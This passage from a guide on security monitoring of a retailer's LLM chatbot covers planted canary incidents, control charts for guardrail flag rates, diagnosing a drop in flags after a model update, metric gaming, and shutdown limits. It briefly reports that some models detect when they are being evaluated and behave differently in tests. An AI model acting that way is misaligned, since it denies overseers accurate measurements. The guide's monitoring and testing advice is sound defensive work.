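Planted incidents avoid this problem because the retailer knows when each one began. A colleague could use an unannounced test account to retrieve the payroll canary, or insert a harmless instruction in an invented delivery note. Suppose the staff on duty detect 14 of 20 planted incidents within a day and three more within a week, but never find the remaining three. The retailer can report that it detected 70% within a day and 85% within a week, counting the missed incidents in the total. Real incidents may be harder to find, since the planted ones contain only what the team thought of.

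### What a combined score hides

An average score can rise even when one metric shows a serious failure. If ten metrics each score 85 out of 100 in September, the average is 85. If nine of them rise to 95 in October, but cross-permission retrieval falls to zero and shop workers can now read payroll data, the average still rises to 85.5.

The same thing can happen within a single metric. For example, the retailer might run 400 test attacks a month, of which 360 are designed to elicit an embarrassing answer and 40 to extract personal data.

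| | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassing answers | 20 of 360 (5.6%) | 9 of 360 (2.5%) |
| Personal data disclosed | 0 of 40 (0%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| All tests | 20 of 400 (5.0%) | 12 of 400 (3.0%) |

The overall attack success rate has fallen, but the tool has begun to disclose personal data. The retailer should set severity levels by the harm done rather than by how many users or systems are affected.

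Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest a risk score of the form

R = f(E, F, I, D, O),

where E is the application's exposure, F is how feasible an attack is, I is its impact, D is the maturity of the defences and O is how well the organisation can reconstruct events. They do not define the function f, so two teams could give the same application different scores. The five factors are still useful for deciding which application to review first. In the monthly report, any severe failure should go at the top of the page.

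### A control chart for the flag rate

A control chart plots a rate over time, with limits that random variation should rarely exceed. For a proportion, *P Chart* gives the limits as

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the normal rate and n is the number of requests. The retailer's guardrail flags 1.1% of 100,000 requests a day and blocks everything it flags. The square root is 0.033%, so the limits are 1.1% ± 0.099%, or about 1.0% to 1.2%. On a normal day, the guardrail should flag between 1,001 and 1,199 requests. Chance alone should produce a result outside the limits only about once a year.

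*P Chart* distinguishes between limits set from initial data and limits set from a fixed standard. The retailer could set limits from its first two months of data and keep them fixed until someone approves a change. If software recalculated the limits every week, a slow decline in the detector's performance would lower them too.

The formula assumes that every request is equally likely to be flagged and that one flag does not make another more likely, but neither is true of real traffic.

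Daily cycles in the flag rate can cause false alarms on a control chart that assumes a constant rate. For example, the retailer might receive 6,000 requests an hour for 16 hours and 500 an hour for the 8 hours of the night. The flag rate might be 1.0% by day and 3.5% at night, when a larger share of the traffic is automated. The daily average would then be 1.1%. A chart of hourly rates based on that average would have an upper limit of 2.5% for an hour with 500 requests, and about nine in ten night hours would exceed it with nothing wrong.

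Weekends can also cause false alarms on the daily chart. If the rate is 1.0% on weekdays and 1.35% at weekends, the weekly average is again 1.1%, but every Saturday and Sunday would trigger an alarm, and so would about half of all weekdays. The retailer can avoid this by comparing each hour or day with the same hour or day in earlier weeks.

Attack campaigns break the second assumption because one person may send hundreds of similar messages, and honest customers also resend blocked messages. If each person whose message is flagged sends it five times, the flags arrive in groups of five and the natural variation is √5 (about 2.2) times what the formula allows. The correct limits would then be about 0.9% to 1.3%. The retailer can reduce this effect by counting flagged users or sessions as well as messages. It should also exclude known campaigns from the data it uses to set the limits.

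The large number of requests makes these problems worse. According to *p’*, a guide to such charts, very large denominators can make the limits so narrow that every point is an outlier. Laney's prime chart widens them to match the variation that actually occurs. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* describes the method. For day i, with flag rate pᵢ and average rate p̄, the retailer first calculates

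zᵢ = (pᵢ − p̄)/σᵢ, where σᵢ = √(p̄(1 − p̄)/nᵢ).

It then finds the average absolute difference between one day's z and the next, and divides it by 1.128 to get σ_z. The new limits are

p̄ ± 3 × σᵢ × σ_z.

If the ordinary formula fits the data, σ_z is about 1 and the limits barely change. If successive values of z differ by 3.4 on average, σ_z is about 3 and the limits become 0.8% to 1.4%. The wider limits prevent many false alarms but also hide smaller real changes, so the retailer should account for regular cycles before widening them.

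Even the narrow limits are poor at detecting missed attacks. In the retailer's illustrative traffic, the guardrail flags 95 attacks and 999 legitimate requests a day. If it stopped catching attacks altogether, it would still flag about 999 requests a day, almost exactly the lower limit of 1,001, so about half of the days would trigger no alarm. With the wider limits, such a failure would almost never trigger an alarm.

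### A fall to 0.6% after a model update

The provider updates the chatbot's model on Monday, and on Tuesday the flag rate is 0.6%. This is below even the widened limits, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A manager might conclude that attacks fell.

Fewer attacks cannot explain the whole fall in flags. The retailer's reviewers had found that attacks made up about 9% of the earlier flags, so even if every attack had stopped, the guardrail would still have flagged about 999 legitimate requests. It flagged only 600 requests in total.

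If the flag rate falls after a model update, the detector may have become weaker, particularly if it uses the same model as the chatbot and the update changed both. It may also have become better at recognising honest customers, which would lower the flag rate without letting more attacks through. The new chatbot model may write fewer answers that break the policy. Or the guardrail may be working normally while some of its records are missing.

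Three measurements can distinguish between most of these explanations. The first is monitoring coverage. The second is the share of known attacks the guardrail catches, which the retailer should measure from the guardrail's responses rather than from the suspect log. The third is the result of running the previous week's stored requests and answers through the current guardrail.

| Explanation | Guardrail records per 100 requests | Known attacks caught | Last week's traffic, checked again |
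|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer attacks, or fewer bad answers from the new model | 100 | Same share as before | About 1.1% flagged |
| Weaker detector | 100 | Smaller share | About 0.6% flagged |
| Better recognition of honest customers | 100 | Same share as before | About 0.6% flagged |
| Missing records | About 55 | Same share as before | About 1.1% flagged |

The last row applies if the retailer divides the guardrail's recorded flags by the web server's request count. If both numbers came from the guardrail's log and records went missing at random, the flag rate would stay at 1.1% even with almost half the records gone, so a steady rate doesn't show that monitoring is complete.

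Separate counts for input and output checks help narrow down the possibilities in the first row. A new chatbot model can change which answers the guardrail flags, but it shouldn't affect a detector that reads only the customers' messages. If input flags fell and the detector itself wasn't changed, the traffic probably changed.

Kenthapadi and colleagues suggest combining distribution shifts in prompts or responses with user feedback to find where a model underperforms. If nearly all of the fall comes from French messages, for instance, the retailer can test the detector on French attacks first.

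Several causes may also occur together. A detector may still catch the known attacks but miss new ones, so reviewers should read a fresh sample of allowed requests before the retailer accepts a harmless explanation. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise treating model updates as security-relevant events, especially when the application has tools or private data. Running the known attacks just before an update and again after it would give the retailer a baseline for comparison.

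### How people can meet a target without improving safety

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), records two concerns raised by practitioners. One is Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to control it. The other is the streetlight effect, looking where data is easy to get. Block rates are a good example of the second because every guardrail produces them automatically, whereas measuring error rates takes hours of review.

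Most of the retailer's metrics are easy to game. If 8 of 200 test attacks succeed, the attack success rate is 4%. Adding 200 easy attacks that all fail lowers it to 2% without any change to the application. A team can also meet a target of zero disclosures by reviewing fewer requests, meet a containment target by closing incidents early, or raise the block rate by blocking more honest customers.

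Some of this may be unintentional, as when a team adds easy tests and thinks it is improving its coverage. The retailer can expose these shortcuts by pairing each target with a second figure. It can publish disclosures with the number of requests reviewed, containment times with the number of incidents that staff had to reopen, and attack success on a fixed set of tests separately from results on new ones. Somebody outside the team should choose the tests and the review sample, and bonuses should not depend on a low number of reported incidents.

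A model may also distort the results by behaving differently in tests than in use. Rao and colleagues cite findings that some models can detect when they are being evaluated. To check for this, the retailer should make some of its tests resemble ordinary customer messages and compare the results with those of its obvious tests.

### Release and shutdown limits

The retailer should set its limits before it sees the results. Once marketing has announced a new chatbot, a leak in one test out of 400 can begin to look acceptable. Pal and colleagues note that acceptable error rates depend on the application. These limits are illustrative:

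| Measure | Hold a release if | Restrict live use if | Action in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Any test causes a confirmed leak | Any disclosure is continuing | Switch off the application that leaked |
| Unauthorised queries | Any runs in staging | Any runs in production | Switch off the database tool |
| Known attacks caught | The share is 5 percentage points below the current version's | The share is below 80% in two runs in a row | Disconnect the chatbot's tools |
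| Legitimate requests blocked | The rate is above 1.5% in a reviewed sample | The rate is above 5% | Restore the previous guardrail policy |
| Monitoring coverage | It is below 99.9% in a rehearsal | It is below 95% for 15 minutes | Switch off the document search and database tool |
| Cost | The median request costs twice as much as before | Hourly spending is five times the usual amount | Pause the accounts that spend the most |

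The first two rows allow no failures because a single failure can expose thousands of people. The limit for known attacks requires two bad runs, since one poor result may be chance. The retailer acts on gaps in monitoring coverage even without any sign of an attack, because it can't tell whether data is leaking if it can't see what the database tool is doing.

Shutting the chatbot down completely for an hour at the busiest times would leave about 6,000 requests unanswered, and some of those customers would telephone instead. The retailer can often switch off only the dangerous part. For example, a chatbot with its tools switched off can still give the opening hours while engineers investigate a faulty refund.

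The number of attempted attacks or blocked messages should not trigger a shutdown by itself. Anyone can raise those numbers by sending more messages, so an attacker could use such a trigger to take the chatbot offline. Triggers based on confirmed harm, test results or loss of monitoring are harder to abuse.

Each limit also needs a condition for restarting and a named person who can act on the limit at any hour without asking the sales department. The database tool, for example, could restart once the cause is fixed, a retest has passed and someone who did not write the fix has given approval. Because an untested switch may not work, the retailer should practise the shutdown in staging twice a year.

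### Where agreed standards are lacking

The NIST report divides the monitoring of deployed AI into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. It defines security monitoring as measuring where a system is potentially vulnerable to attack and misuse. The retailer's metrics also cover other categories. Monitoring coverage, for example, belongs mostly to operations, and false blocks belong mostly to functionality.

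Rao and colleagues catalogue problems, drawing on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers. Workshop participants described a lack of standards to monitor against, and some were unsure what to measure at all. They wanted baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction, which a control chart and release limits provide. The report sets no metrics or limits of its own, so neither a 1.1% flag rate nor a 24-hour detection target has official backing.

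It also does not settle how often to monitor. One participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous. The frequencies in the retailer's table are therefore a judgement based on how quickly each kind of harm can grow. A runaway query can become expensive within an hour. Disclosures are counted monthly because a daily count would be too noisy.

Another gap is in true labels, which research cited by Rao and colleagues describes as often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable after deployment. This supports using small reviewed samples and planted incidents, but the retailer's miss rate will remain uncertain even if its dashboard looks good.

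The report is good evidence of what practitioners felt they lacked in mid-2025, when the workshops and literature search ended. It can't show how common each problem is, because the participants were a selected group. Some gaps may have narrowed since, but in June 2026 Hashemi Natanzi and Tang still listed standard incident categories and evidence formats for LLM applications as future work.

Monitoring is difficult partly because it depends on how the application is used. A hospital and a retailer should not have the same limit for wrong answers, but they could agree on definitions, such as what counts as a disclosure and when an incident begins. Incident databases do not yet share even the criteria for which incidents to include, according to work that Rao and colleagues cite.

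Until such definitions exist, published rates from different companies are hard to compare. Three disclosures in three million requests is a rate of one per million requests, but five per million conversations if the average conversation has five requests. A company that reviews 100 answers a month will confirm fewer disclosures than an equally safe one that reviews 90,000. Anyone choosing between two suppliers needs to know how each one defines a disclosure, what it divides by and how many answers it reviewed.
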